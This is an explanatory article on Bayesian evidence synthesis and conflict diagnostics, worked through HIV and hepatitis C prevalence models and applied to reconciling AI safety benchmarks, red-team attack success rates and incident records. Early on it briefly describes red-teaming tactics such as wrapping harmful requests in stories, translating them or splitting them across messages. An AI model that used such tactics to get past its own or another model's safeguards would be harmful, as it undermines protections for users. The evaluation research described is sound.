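# Reconciling conflicting evidence about AI safety with Bayesian evidence synthesis

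## Three kinds of evidence about a model, and why they disagree

Bayesian evidence synthesis is a statistical method that combines several imperfect sources of data to estimate a quantity nobody can observe directly. Epidemiologists have used it since the early 2000s, notably to estimate how many people carry HIV. It suits them because their sources often contradict each other, and the method offers ways to detect contradictions and estimate how far off a source is. People who judge whether an AI model is safe to use also have several imperfect sources that contradict each other, but whether the method would help them is an open question.

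Suppose a company builds a chatbot. Before release, its staff test the model on 520 harmful requests, and it refuses them all. The company then hires outside specialists to attack the model, and within a day they get it to produce dangerous instructions it was supposed to withhold. The company releases it anyway. Over the following months, a few of its several million users report that its advice hurt them or someone in their family.

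Any sensible view of the model has to account for the 520 refusals, the successful attack, and the harm to users, which we assume happened. Dismissing the attack as a stunt because of the refusals ignores some of this evidence, and so does treating one successful attack as decisive.

### What the evidence consists of

The 520 prompts are a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators run the same way on every model. The prompts can be mundane. In a pilot evaluation of chatbots by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the fixed prompts for a meal planner included a request for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs that took account of a nut allergy. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for risks defined in advance and 166 rely mainly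 or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate.

Developers, outside evaluators, and companies that deploy other people's models all run benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* addresses all three groups. Much of this testing happens before release, because companies and governments base release decisions partly on the scores, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was guided by over 100 experts. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test later. Because the prompts are fixed, evaluators can compare two models, or this month's version with last month's, but nobody follows up on a suspicious half-answer.

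Red-teaming is a search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the searchers adapt as they go. If a blunt request fails, they might put it in a short story, translate it, or spread it over ten innocent-looking messages. In NIST's pilot, red-teamers tried to make a television chatbot reveal plot twists, a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information, and then recorded how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Many AI companies have their own red teams, and outsiders red-team models too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the current state of the art as a mix of automated and manual attacks.

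Red teams used to report a list of weaknesses. Increasingly, they also report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which a judge ruled that an attack had succeeded. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a crude program that looks for certain words in the answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for using the term for different quantities, sometimes within one study. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the outcome also depends on the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools, among other things. The report adds that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

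An incident record is a report of harm or misbehaviour by a model that people are already using. Nobody designs it as a measurement; it starts when a user complains, a family sues, a journalist writes a story, or the developer's monitoring software flags a conversation. Public bodies and non-profit groups then gather these reports into databases. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew on three of these databases and coded 1,331 incidents that involved children, 1,143 of them from an OECD monitor. In one incident, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student holding it.

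Definitions of an incident vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts near misses, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred. The same event can therefore be recorded in one place and not in another. Few people are required to report incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of May 2026, AI-specific reporting duties existed only in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. Those duties are narrow and don't cover most AI use.

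In the invented case, the company's staff sent plain requests from a list, while the specialists tried to get the worst answer they could. The users weren't looking for bad answers, but there were millions of them, with needs and habits that no test designer had written down. Such differences in conditions can produce different results from the same model, which makes the disagreement in the invented case less surprising. The results don't always fall in the order one would guess. The meal planner in NIST's pilot did worse on the fixed prompts than under attack or in ordinary use.

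Some harm also occurs without a defective answer that a test could catch. Jiao and colleagues describe students in Almendralejo, Spain, who used an image app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The app worked as designed. Across all the cases they collected, harm to children was associated more often with misuse, weak governance and the deployment setting than with model defects. The researchers call this finding provisional because the two people coding each case agreed only moderately about what had failed.

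The three kinds of evidence can also disagree because of simple errors. A scoring program might count a refusal as compliance, a red team might give up an hour too early, or a user might blame the chatbot for something it did not cause.

### How far one result should move a belief

A result favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is, and a larger ratio means stronger evidence for the first hypothesis. The odds after seeing the result are the odds held beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

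Suppose the chatbot is either leaky, giving a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 requests like those in the test, or tight, giving one to 1 in 100,000. The reader initially thinks the two equally likely. The probability of seeing no harmful answers in 520 prompts is 99.5% for a tight model and 59.4% (0.999^520) for a leaky one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.995 divided by 0.594, or about 1.7. Seeing no harmful answers moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.7:1, which raises the reader's confidence that the model is tight from 50% to about 63%.

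A run of 520 straight refusals does little to distinguish a model that fails 1 request in 1,000 from a safer one. If the alternative had been a model that fails 1 request in 100, the likelihood ratio would have been about 185, which would nearly settle the question. A clean benchmark of this size is therefore strong evidence against a high failure rate but weak evidence against a low one. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a million such requests would still produce about a thousand harmful answers.

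The reader might guess that competent attackers would break 90% of leaky models within a day and 60% of tight ones, since determined people get into most models eventually. The red team's success would then be 1.5 times as probable if the model is leaky. Dividing 1.7 by 1.5 leaves odds of about 1.1:1, or 53%, that the model is tight. This is close to where the reader started, because the two seemingly contradictory results nearly cancel.

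The arithmetic was easy because of two assumptions. The first is that the 520 prompts are a random sample of the requests whose failure rate the reader cares about. The second is that the benchmark's errors are independent of the red team's; otherwise, the ratios can't be combined by simple multiplication and division.

### A disease as the model case

Both assumptions also appear in the study of disease, where they are easier to see. Suppose a city's health department wants to know what share of adults carry hepatitis C. It can't test every adult, and many carriers don't know they are infected. The true prevalence is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from data that depend on it. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) gives the severity of a disease and the effectiveness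 of a treatment as other examples.

It helps to distinguish the hidden quantity we want to estimate from the data we observe. Watson and Lilford (2016), in *Integrating multiple sources of evidence*, illustrate this with harm from medicines in hospitals. Reviewers look for harm in patients' case notes, but they apply different thresholds, and some hospitals keep better notes than others. Two hospitals can therefore report different rates even when their patients suffer the same amount of harm.

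*A Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Approach to Estimate Disease Prevalence in Hard-To-Reach Populations* (2018) deals with this problem for hepatitis C in New York City. No single source represented the whole city, but several covered parts of it, each with its own biases. Records from a drug treatment clinic, for instance, could be used to estimate without bias how common the infection was among people who inject drugs, but not how many New Yorkers inject drugs, because a clinic's patients are not a representative sample of the city.

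An estimand is the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate. The estimand for the clinic's records is prevalence among people who inject drugs, while for the health department it is prevalence among all adults. Two sources with different estimands can give very different numbers even when neither has made an error. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which researchers compare two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Recruiting more patients would not fix that comparison. No medical journal would publish it, but Chouldechova and colleagues think comparisons of attack success rates commonly have the same flaw.

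The multiplication assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the latent variables are known, one source's error gives no information about another's. A household survey and a set of clinic records will tend to rise and fall together because both depend on how much infection there is. This is the reason for consulting them, and it doesn't violate the assumption. But the assumption fails if both send their blood samples to the same laboratory and the laboratory's test misses one infection in five. Someone who knew the true prevalence and saw that the survey's figure was too low could then predict that the clinic's figure would be too low as well. The agreement between them would look like confirmation, but it would partly be the same error counted twice.

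### What would have to hold for AI models

When an epidemiologist's sources disagree, evidence synthesis can combine them all in one probability model, in which several sources inform shared latent variables. A check can then show whether the sources disagree by more than chance would explain. *Estimation of HIV Burden through Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2014) lists the ease of adding parameters for a source's bias as an advantage of the Bayesian approach. With these parameters, researchers can learn about both the latent variables and the sources' biases from a disagreement. By 2018 the approach had become the British government's key method for estimating how common HIV is.

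Epidemiologists who study causes rather than prevalence use a looser version of the idea, which they call triangulation. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) treat inconsistent results as a guide to what researchers should study next, provided the researchers understand how each approach could mislead. They consider triangulation valid only if the approaches address the same underlying question and their main biases are unrelated. Running several statistical methods on one dataset does not qualify, because flaws in the data would affect every result.

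Mengesha and colleagues compare AI systems to pathogens because both reach populations of unknown size, exposure is hard to measure and reporting is patchy. They use methods from epidemiology to interpret incident counts. Other researchers are wary of combining evidence. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, surveyed 373 studies and concluded that evaluators should report a model's capabilities, its behaviour under test and its developer's disclosures separately rather than combine them into one safety score.

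An evidence synthesis can estimate something narrower than a safety score, such as how often a particular AI model gives its users a particular kind of harmful answer. When a benchmark, a red team and a set of incident records disagree about the AI model, one probability model can use their disagreement to estimate both that rate and the bias in each source, but only under two conditions.

1. The sources bear on a common quantity. Their estimands may differ, as the clinic's and the city's do, but there must be a defensible equation that connects each of them to the same latent variable.
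2. Their errors are independent once that latent variable is known, or else the probability model represents the causes that they share.

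## How several sources estimate one hidden quantity, and how conflict is detected

An evidence synthesis needs an equation that connects each source to the latent variables. A small model of HIV in London illustrates these equations and how they can expose a source that doesn't fit. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo estimation of a multi-parameter decision model* (Ades and Cliffe, 2002) uses the model to compare two policies: testing every pregnant woman for HIV, or testing only those at high risk. England had already chosen universal testing, so the decision didn't depend on the result, but the model is small enough for a reader to check the main disagreement between its sources with a calculator.

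Only universal testing would reach the women at low risk, so the comparison depended on whether enough of them carried HIV without knowing it to justify the cost. None of the available studies measured how common HIV was in that group, so it had to be inferred from studies of other things.

### Nine unknowns and twelve sources

The model sorts pregnant women into three groups: those born in sub-Saharan Africa, those who inject drugs or used to, and everyone else. A letter stands for each unknown.

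- a and b are the shares of women in the African-born group and the injecting group. The remaining share, 1 − a − b, is written r here.
- c, d and e are the shares infected with HIV among African-born women, injecting women and the rest.
- f, g and h are the shares of infected women who already have a diagnosis, in the same order.
- w is the share of infections among African-born women that belong to one strain of the virus, subtype B.

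These nine unknowns are the basic parameters. Every other quantity in the model is a functional parameter, meaning that it can be calculated from them. For instance, the share of all pregnant women who have HIV is ac + bd + er. A source gives direct evidence on a basic parameter if it measures that parameter alone, and indirect evidence if it measures a function of that parameter and others.

| Source | What it measured | Count | Formula |
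|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women born in sub-Saharan Africa | 11,044 of 104,577 | a |
| 2 | Women who had injected drugs in the last five years | 12 of 882 | b |
| 3 | HIV in African-born women | 252 of 15,428 | c |
| 4 | HIV in women who inject drugs | 10 of 473 | d |
| 5 | HIV in women not born in sub-Saharan Africa | 74 of 136,139 | (bd + er) / (1 − a) |
| 6 | HIV in all pregnant women | 254 of 102,287 | ac + bd + er |
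| 7 | African-born women among those diagnosed | 43 of 60 | acf / (acf + bdg + erh) |
| 8 | Injecting women among those diagnosed who were not African-born | 4 of 17 | bdg / (bdg + erh) |
| 9 | Infected women who already had a diagnosis | 87 of 254 | (acf + bdg + erh) / (ac + bd + er) |
| 10 | Infected injecting women who already had a diagnosis | 12 of 15 | g |
| 11 | Subtype B in infected African-born women | 14 of 118 | w |
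| 12 | Subtype B in other infected women | 5 of 31 | (bd + wer) / (bd + er) |

Source 1 comes from birth registrations and source 2 from a 1990 national survey of sexual behaviour. Ades and Cliffe adjusted the survey's result for London and for its sampling method, so 12 and 882 are not raw counts. Source 4 comes from anonymous tests of drug users at clinics. Sources 3 and 5 come from tests of newborn babies' blood, in which antibodies show whether the mother is infected.

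Six of the basic parameters have direct evidence, but the other three, e, f and h, do not. Answering the policy question requires e, the prevalence among low-risk women, which can still be estimated indirectly. Source 5 covers injecting and low-risk women together, so an analyst who knows how many of the infected women inject drugs can subtract them and attribute the remaining infections to the low-risk group.

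Statisticians draw such a model as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows connect the quantities and never form a loop. Arrows run from the basic parameters at the top to the functional parameters, and from each functional parameter to the data that depend on it. The graph shows how far a mistake could spread. The share of women who inject drugs, b, enters seven of the twelve formulas, so an error in source 2 could distort the interpretation of six other sources.

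De Angelis and Presanis (2018), in *Analysing Multiple Epidemic Data Sources*, give the general rule for combining the sources. With twelve of them, it reads:

posterior ∝ prior × L1 × L2 × … × L12

The prior describes how plausible each set of values for the basic parameters was before anyone looked at the data. Ades and Cliffe chose flat priors, which favour no value over another. Each L is a likelihood, the probability of one source's data given a set of values. For source 2 it is proportional to b^12 × (1 − b)^870, because 12 women injected drugs and 870 did not. The posterior describes how plausible each set of values is given all the data. A set of values gets a high posterior if it makes all twelve results fairly probable, and a low one if it makes even one result very improbable. Multiplying the likelihoods requires conditional independence, as it did for the benchmark and the red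 team.

No simple formula gives the posterior distribution, so a computer uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw a large sample of parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. In 2002 this took an ordinary PC about two minutes.

A conflict could be detected only because the model has twelve sources for nine unknowns. A model with nine unknowns can often match nine results exactly, even when the results conflict. Ades and Cliffe joke about the "marvellous coincidence" that the literature always seems to supply exactly enough data to fill in a decision model. They tried six subsets of their own sources, each just large enough to calculate the benefit of universal testing. The expected benefit ranged from about £164,000 to £714 million a year across these subsets, compared with about £1 million when they used all twelve sources.

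The same limit applies to AI models. If an evaluator has one benchmark score, one attack success rate and one incident count, a probability model with three unknowns can usually fit all three numbers, so they will not appear to conflict.

### One share, calculated three ways

Among infected women not born in sub-Saharan Africa, the share who inject drugs determines how many infections are left for the low-risk group. The twelve sources provide three separate ways to calculate this share, each taking a few lines of arithmetic.

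The most obvious estimate uses the direct evidence on injecting women. Out of 100,000 pregnant women, source 2 implies that 1,361 inject drugs, and source 4 implies that 2.11% of those, or 28.8 women, are infected. Source 1 implies that 89,439 of the 100,000 were not born in sub-Saharan Africa, and source 5 implies that about 0.0544% of those, or 48.6 women, are infected. Injecting women therefore account for 28.8 / 48.6, or 59%, of the infections among women not born in sub-Saharan Africa.

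Another route uses the strain of the virus. Ades and Cliffe took it as known that infections in injecting drug users were always subtype B. They also assumed, with some support from earlier research, that low-risk women had the same mix of strains as African-born women. If s is the share we want, the proportion of subtype B among infected women not born in Africa should be s + w(1 − s). Solving for s with the data from sources 11 and 12 gives:

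s = (0.161 − 0.119) / (1 − 0.119) ≈ 0.05

Estimated this way, women who inject drugs account for about 5% of the infections, not 59%. If 59% were right, we would expect about 20 of the 31 samples in source 12 to be subtype B, but the laboratory found 5.

Records of earlier diagnoses provide another estimate. Out of 100,000 pregnant women, 248 are infected (source 6), and 85 of those already have a diagnosis (source 9). About 24 of the 85 were not born in sub-Saharan Africa (source 7), and 5.7 of the 24 inject drugs (source 8). Since 80% of infected injecting women have a diagnosis (source 10), there should be 5.7 / 0.8, or 7.1, infected injecting women in total. Dividing by the same 48.6 gives 15%.

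The choice between these figures affects e. A share of 59% leaves about 2.3 infections per 10,000 low-risk women, while a share of 5% leaves 5.3.

The counts are too small to show that source 2 or source 4 is wrong. If the survey had found 6 injecting women instead of 12, and the clinics 5 infections instead of 10, the direct route would have given 15%. Four more subtype B samples in source 12 would have raised the estimate from the strains to 19%. Any one of these differences could arise by chance. An analyst has to carry the uncertainty in every source through the equations at once to find out how improbable the whole disagreement is.

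Fitting the model to all twelve sources isn't enough to answer the question. The combined fit puts the share at about 20%, which matches none of the three figures, and the estimate looks reassuringly precise. For the proportion of subtype B in source 12, the fit gives 29%, with a 95% interval from 20% to 39%. The laboratory found 16%, which is outside that interval.

Ades and Cliffe noticed the problem by checking how well the model fitted each source. They used the deviance, a measure of misfit that should average about 1 per source when the data and model are consistent. The deviance was 2.9 for source 2, 3.4 for source 4 and 3.0 for source 12, and the total for all twelve sources was 19.3. Removing source 12 reduced the total to 16.0, still too high for eleven sources. Removing either source 2 or source 4 instead reduced it to 11.5, about what one would expect if the remaining eleven were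 consistent.

### Splitting a node

Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013) returned to the London data with a more formal test, node-splitting, in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*. The test splits one quantity in the graph, called a node, into two. It works as follows for d, the share of injecting women who have HIV.

1. **Copy the parameter.** The analyst replaces d with two quantities, a direct copy and an indirect copy, and drops the requirement that they be equal.
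2. **Estimate each copy from its own sources.** The direct copy depends only on source 4. The indirect copy depends on the other eleven sources and the equations that connect them.
3. **Subtract.** The computer draws a value for each copy from its posterior and records the difference, δ. It repeats this thousands of times.
4. **See where zero falls.** If the sources agree, zero should be an unremarkable value for δ. If nearly all the differences lie on one side of zero, the two groups of sources conflict.

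The direct copy also needs a prior, and a strongly informative one would distort the comparison. Presanis and colleagues used a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice meant to have little influence on the result. For some parameters, it also makes sense to compare the copies on a transformed scale, such as the log scale, where a flat prior is reasonable.

The conflict p-value turns the last step into a number:

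c = 2 × the smaller of Pr(δ > 0) and 1 − Pr(δ > 0)

If δ is above zero in 1% of the draws, c is 0.02. This formula suits a distribution with one peak and similar tails on both sides, and Presanis and colleagues give alternatives for other shapes. A small c means strong conflict. They admit that the name is a little unfortunate, since c measures consistency. When the two copies agree and their posteriors are roughly bell-shaped, c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it will be below 0.05 about one time in twenty.

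For source 4 alone, the 95% interval for d runs from about 1.1% to 3.7%. Ades and Cliffe estimated d from the other eleven sources and got an interval of 0.15% to 1.2%. The two intervals barely overlap, so the copies could be equal only if the direct one were unusually low and the indirect one unusually high. A rough calculation from the two intervals, treating both distributions as bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, gives a c of about 0.01.

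Presanis and colleagues split each of the six basic parameters that had direct evidence. They then split the model at each of the twelve sources, comparing the source's measurement with the value predicted from the other eleven. Each analysis led them to conclude that studies 2 and 4 conflicted with the rest.

Possibly only one of the two studies was wrong. Sources 2 and 4 together put the product bd, the number of infected injecting women, at 29 per 100,000, while the records of earlier diagnoses put it at about 7. Lowering either b or d would fix the mismatch. The test of source 2 compares it with the other eleven sources, including source 4, so a good survey can fail because of a bad clinic sample. The deviance also couldn't show which source was at fault, because removing either one improved the fit by exactly the same amount.

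A faulty equation can also cause a conflict. For example, the assumption about strains in low-risk women might have been false. It is probably not the main cause here, because the diagnosis records don't depend on it and also point to a low share.

Ades and Cliffe resolved the conflict using what they knew about the studies. The survey had used a structured, representative sample. The clinics had tested current and probably long-term drug users, who are more likely to have HIV than pregnant women who injected drugs at some point in their lives. Source 4 may have been accurate, but it measured prevalence among clinic patients, and the model had treated it as prevalence among pregnant women.

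They preferred to leave it out, which lowered the estimate of d to 0.5%, compared with 1.2% in the combined fit and 2.1% in the clinics. A serious conflict about one quantity in a model can have almost no effect on the decision, and here the policy conclusion barely changed. The expected benefit of universal testing rose from £1.03 million to £1.15 million a year.

### What node-splitting can miss

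An analyst who tests every node can find apparent conflicts by chance. With twelve independent tests and no real conflict, the chance that at least one c falls below 0.05 is 46% (1 − 0.95^12). But tests within one model are not independent, because the same sources appear in many of the splits.

Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2017), in *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework*, correct for both problems. They calculate how large the largest discrepancy would be by chance, given the correlations between the tests, and judge each discrepancy against that. They tried this on a model of HIV among men who have sex with men in Poland. Its three basic parameters were the share of men who belong to this group, the share of the group with HIV, and the share of those infections that had been diagnosed.

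Simple arithmetic shows that these sources conflict. In one source, 35 of 1,536 men belonged to the group. In another, 113 of 2,840 men in the group had diagnosed HIV. Applied to the model's population of 15.7 million, these proportions imply about 14,300 diagnosed men, but a third source put the upper limit at about 5,000.

The researchers first compared the model's priors with each source. The unadjusted c was 0.008 for the upper limit and 0.039 for the number of diagnosed men, and the correction raised these to 0.175 and 0.058. A single test of all the comparisons together gave 0.001, which indicates a conflict that an analyst looking only at the corrected values might have missed.

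Part of the conflict came from the priors. Each basic parameter had a seemingly neutral flat prior between 0 and 1. These priors each average one half, so the product of the parameters averages one eighth, which implied about 2 million diagnosed men before any data were included. In further tests, the researchers removed one or two sources at a time and compared them with the rest. The conflict over the share of men in the group was still detected after correcting for 28 tests, with a c of 0.031.

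How an analyst divides the evidence also affects the result of the conflict test. For the 2017 paper's 24 trials of programmes to help people stop smoking, the test for any conflict gave 0.947 under one division and 0.234 under another. The test can detect a contradiction between two sources only if they are on opposite sides of the split. If they are on the same side, their disagreement may only make that side's estimate less certain.

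Checking many splits takes computing time, because each one means fitting the model again. This hardly matters for a model that runs in two minutes, but it matters more for one like the 2009 influenza pandemic synthesis that Presanis and colleagues also tested, which needed three runs of a million steps each.

Vague sources are a more serious difficulty because they can hide bias. Suppose the London clinics had tested 47 women instead of 473 and found one infection. The rate would still be 2.1%, and the bias from sampling the wrong women would be the same size. But the interval for d would stretch from roughly 0.2% to 9%, and the conflict with the other sources would disappear.

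This happened with the influenza data. The test found some evidence of conflict among children but none in the adult age groups, because the blood surveys of adults were so small. De Angelis and Presanis describe another case, in which three groups of evidence about hospital admissions overlapped so much that no conflict was detectable. Combining them produced a compromise that looked much more precise than any of the three. A large c can therefore mean that the sources agree, or that one of them is too uncertain for the test to detect a conflict. Similarly, a handful of incident reports about a chatbot would seldom conflict with a benchmark, even a very misleading one.

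To save time, Presanis and colleagues suggest looking for sources that fit badly and splitting the model only there, but they also show how this can fail. In the influenza synthesis, the model accommodated the conflict by lowering its estimate of the share of infected people who develop symptoms to an implausible range. The conflict therefore did not show up as a poor fit to the data, and an analyst who checked only the fit would have missed it. In a synthesis for an AI model, an unmeasured quantity such as the share of harmed users who file a report could absorb a conflict in the same way.

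### Testing for a particular kind of departure

Node-splitting can show where two groups of sources disagree, but not what sort of change to the model would reconcile them. In November 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed a check in which the analyst guesses what is wrong with the model and adds a parameter to represent it. The analyst then tests whether moving that parameter away from its original value would improve the model's fit to the data. The rate at which the fit would improve is called the score.

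The simulated example has five groups with ten measurements each. Each group has its own mean, θ, and the model assumes these means are scattered around a common centre, β, with a standard deviation of 5. If the analyst suspects that one group is further from β than this allows, the extra parameter, α, multiplies the standard deviation, making it 5α. Setting α to 1 gives back the original model.

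The score is the slope of the logarithm of θ's probability density as α increases from 1. For this model it works out to:

score = z² − 1, where z = (θ − β) / 5

A group at the centre scores −1, because a wider spread would make its position less probable. A group three standard deviations from the centre scores 8. To judge whether a score is surprising, the analyst simulates groups from the original model and counts how many score at least as high. Only about 0.3% of simulated groups reach 8. A group half a standard deviation from the centre scores −0.75, and about 62% of simulated groups score at least that high.

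In practice θ and β are unknown, so the check has to allow for uncertainty about both. It proceeds in four steps.

1. Set one group aside, estimate β and the measurement error from the others, and draw many plausible values.
2. For each draw, hold those values fixed and draw a value of θ using the data from the group that was set aside.
3. Compare its score with scores simulated from the original model, which gives one p-value per draw.
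4. Combine the p-values into one number.

The last step is difficult because the p-values all come from the same data and are far from independent. Yang and colleagues tried two existing methods. The minimum-p method orders the p-values and uses a bound that holds however they depend on each other. The half-Cauchy method transforms them so that very small values count heavily, then adds them up. The table shows the results for group 3, whose mean the researchers moved away from those of the other groups, and includes node-splitting for comparison.

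| Mean of group 3 | Half-Cauchy | Minimum-p | Node-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moved | 0.998 | 0.586 | 0.351 |
| Set to 15 | 0.020 | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| Set to 20 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The four groups that had not been moved showed no sign of conflict. At a mean of 20, their half-Cauchy values were all above 0.85 and their node-splitting values were all at least 0.28.

A larger simulation was less clear-cut. It had 30 groups of 50 measurements, and the researchers set the means of three groups to 20. The half-Cauchy values for those three were 0.042, 0.052 and 0.036, so one narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. Node-splitting gave 0.038, 0.043 and 0.035. Two groups whose means the researchers had not changed had half-Cauchy values of 0.18 and 0.17, low enough to make an analyst check them.

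On this evidence, the new score check is about as good as node-splitting at finding an outlying group. Yang and colleagues don't claim it is better at this, but they see an advantage in more complicated models. In a later influenza synthesis, node-splitting was hard to apply because the parameters in some parts of the model could not be determined from those parts alone. The score check still worked and pointed to a possible conflict involving the intensive-care data for people aged 15 and over.

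The analyst's choice of departure determines what the check can find. A check on the spread can't distinguish a group far above the centre from one equally far below it, because z² is the same for both. A parameter that shifts the centre would produce a positive or negative score. An analyst who suspects that a benchmark understates a chatbot's failure rate would want that version, because it tests for an error in one direction. But the check doesn't help an analyst who has no idea what might be wrong, and a poorly chosen parameter may miss a real conflict.

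It is also slower than node-splitting, since the computer has to refit part of the model for every draw. The usual thresholds aren't much use either. Yang and colleagues found that groups without conflict could have combined values below 0.25, a cut-off earlier researchers had suggested for the minimum-p method. They recommend comparing the values with each other and looking at the full spread of p-values before drawing a conclusion.

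If the check finds a conflict, the analyst can try to repair the model using the extra parameter, which was fixed at its original value during the test. The analyst can now estimate it from the data and see whether the conflict goes away.

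## Resolving a conflict by modelling the bias

Model expansion means adding parameters to a model so that it can represent a bias or difference it had ignored. In the London HIV model, the formula for source 4 equated the infection rate among drug users at clinics with the rate among pregnant women who inject drugs. An analyst could expand the model by letting the two rates differ and estimating how far apart they are. *Estimation of HIV Burden through Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* gives the general form:

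θ′ = θ + ε

Here θ is the quantity of interest, θ′ is what the source measures, and the bias parameter ε is how far the source systematically departs from θ. Analysts often apply the equation on a logarithmic scale, where adding a constant multiplies the original rate.

### Dropping, down-weighting and cutting

Ades and Cliffe preferred to drop source 4, which is the simplest response to a conflict. But De Angelis, Presanis and colleagues (2015) argue in *Four key challenges in infectious disease modelling using data from multiple sources* that dropping data loses information and can introduce a new bias, because the analyst chooses which evidence to keep.

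Another response is to inflate the source's variance, treating its result as less precise than the sample size implies. A power prior can do this by raising the source's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of 0.25, a sample of 400 people counts like a sample of 100. Analysts can also set weights by study design. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives randomized trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. With these weights, analysts can discount a source without specifying whether its figure is too high or too low.

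An analyst can also use a cut, which blocks the flow of information in one direction rather than in both, as node-splitting does. The analyst estimates θ without the suspect source, then uses that estimate to interpret the source's data without letting the data change it. This is useful when a source is doubtful on one quantity but necessary for another. Presanis and colleagues used a cut in a study of the growth of 30 rats, so that data from the rat they were checking couldn't influence the estimate of measurement error. The disadvantage of a cut is that the suspect source can't correct the others, even if it is right.

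### Two sources and one bias parameter

The simplest expansion has two sources. Source 1 measures θ and gives the result y₁ with standard error s₁. Source 2 measures θ + δ, where δ is its bias, and gives y₂ with standard error s₂. (In node-splitting, δ was the difference between two copies of a parameter.) The analyst gives δ a normal prior whose mean m is the best guess at the bias and whose standard deviation τ expresses how unsure the analyst is about it.

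Subtracting m from y₂ removes the part of the bias that the analyst expected. The result still differs from θ for two reasons: the unexpected part of the bias, with variance τ², and sampling error, with variance s₂². If these are independent, their variances add up. So y₂ − m is a measurement of θ with variance s₂² + τ². The standard way to combine independent measurements is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

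w₁ = 1/s₁² and w₂ = 1/(s₂² + τ²)

estimate of θ = [w₁y₁ + w₂(y₂ − m)] / (w₁ + w₂)

With a flat prior on θ, this is the posterior mean, and the posterior variance is 1/(w₁ + w₂). If m and τ are both 0, the formula is plain pooling, as if neither source were biased. If τ is very large, w₂ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to y₁, which in effect excludes source 2.

Suppose a household survey puts the prevalence of hepatitis C in a city at 2.0%, with a standard error of 0.4 points, and blood tests on hospital patients put it at 4.0%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. The 2-point gap is four times its standard error, far more than chance would explain. Hospital patients are sicker than other people, so an analyst might expect the hospital figure to be too high.

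| Assumed bias in the hospital figure | m | τ | Hospital's share of the weight | Estimate of θ (95% interval) | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 64% | 3.3% (2.8 to 3.8) | 0 |
| Exactly 1 point | 1 | 0 | 64% | 2.6% (2.2 to 3.1) | 1.0 |
| About 1 point, fairly sure | 1 | 0.4 | 39% | 2.4% (1.8 to 3.0) | 1.4 |
| About 1 point, unsure | 1 | 1 | 13% | 2.1% (1.4 to 2.9) | 1.8 |
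| Could be almost anything | 1 | 5 | 1% | 2.0% (1.2 to 2.8) | 2.0 |

Plain pooling gives an interval that contains neither source's figure, and no other row has a narrower one.

If m is 0, adding a bias parameter has the same effect as adding τ² to the variance of source 2. Testing more patients reduces s₂ but not τ, so w₂ can never exceed 1/τ². With τ at 1 point, the hospital's weight would stay below a sixth of the survey's even if the hospital tested a million patients. Under a power prior, the hospital's weight would keep growing with the number of patients until it far exceeded the survey's.

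### A census and a survey that disagreed

*Conflicting evidence in a Bayesian synthesis of surveillance data* (2008) tried exclusion and expansion on a real conflict. The model estimated how many people aged 15 to 44 in England and Wales had HIV. It divided this population into groups that didn't overlap, and estimated each group's share of the population, the share of the group with HIV, and the share of those infections that doctors had diagnosed.

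At a given prevalence, overestimating the size of a group by 20% also overestimates its number of infections by 20%. The census and a survey gave conflicting figures for the number of women born in sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers found the conflict by using the deviance to look for data that the model fitted badly, as Ades and Cliffe had done.

They traced the conflict to their assumption that the survey was more representative than it was. A survey can represent a country well overall and still include too many or too few people from a small group.

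Exclusion drops the survey's figure and estimates the group's size from the census. Expansion keeps the figure but adds a parameter for the difference between the share of African-born women in the survey and their share in the population. If the prior on this parameter is wide, the two approaches should give almost the same group size, as the two-source formula implies. But expansion also estimates the survey's bias, which analysts can compare with next year's. This estimate matters if they need the survey for other purposes, because a survey that misrepresents one group may misrepresent others, and analysts should at least check. In the version of the model described in *Estimation of HIV Burden through Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, for example, a behavioural survey supplied the sizes of the groups that official population figures didn't cover.

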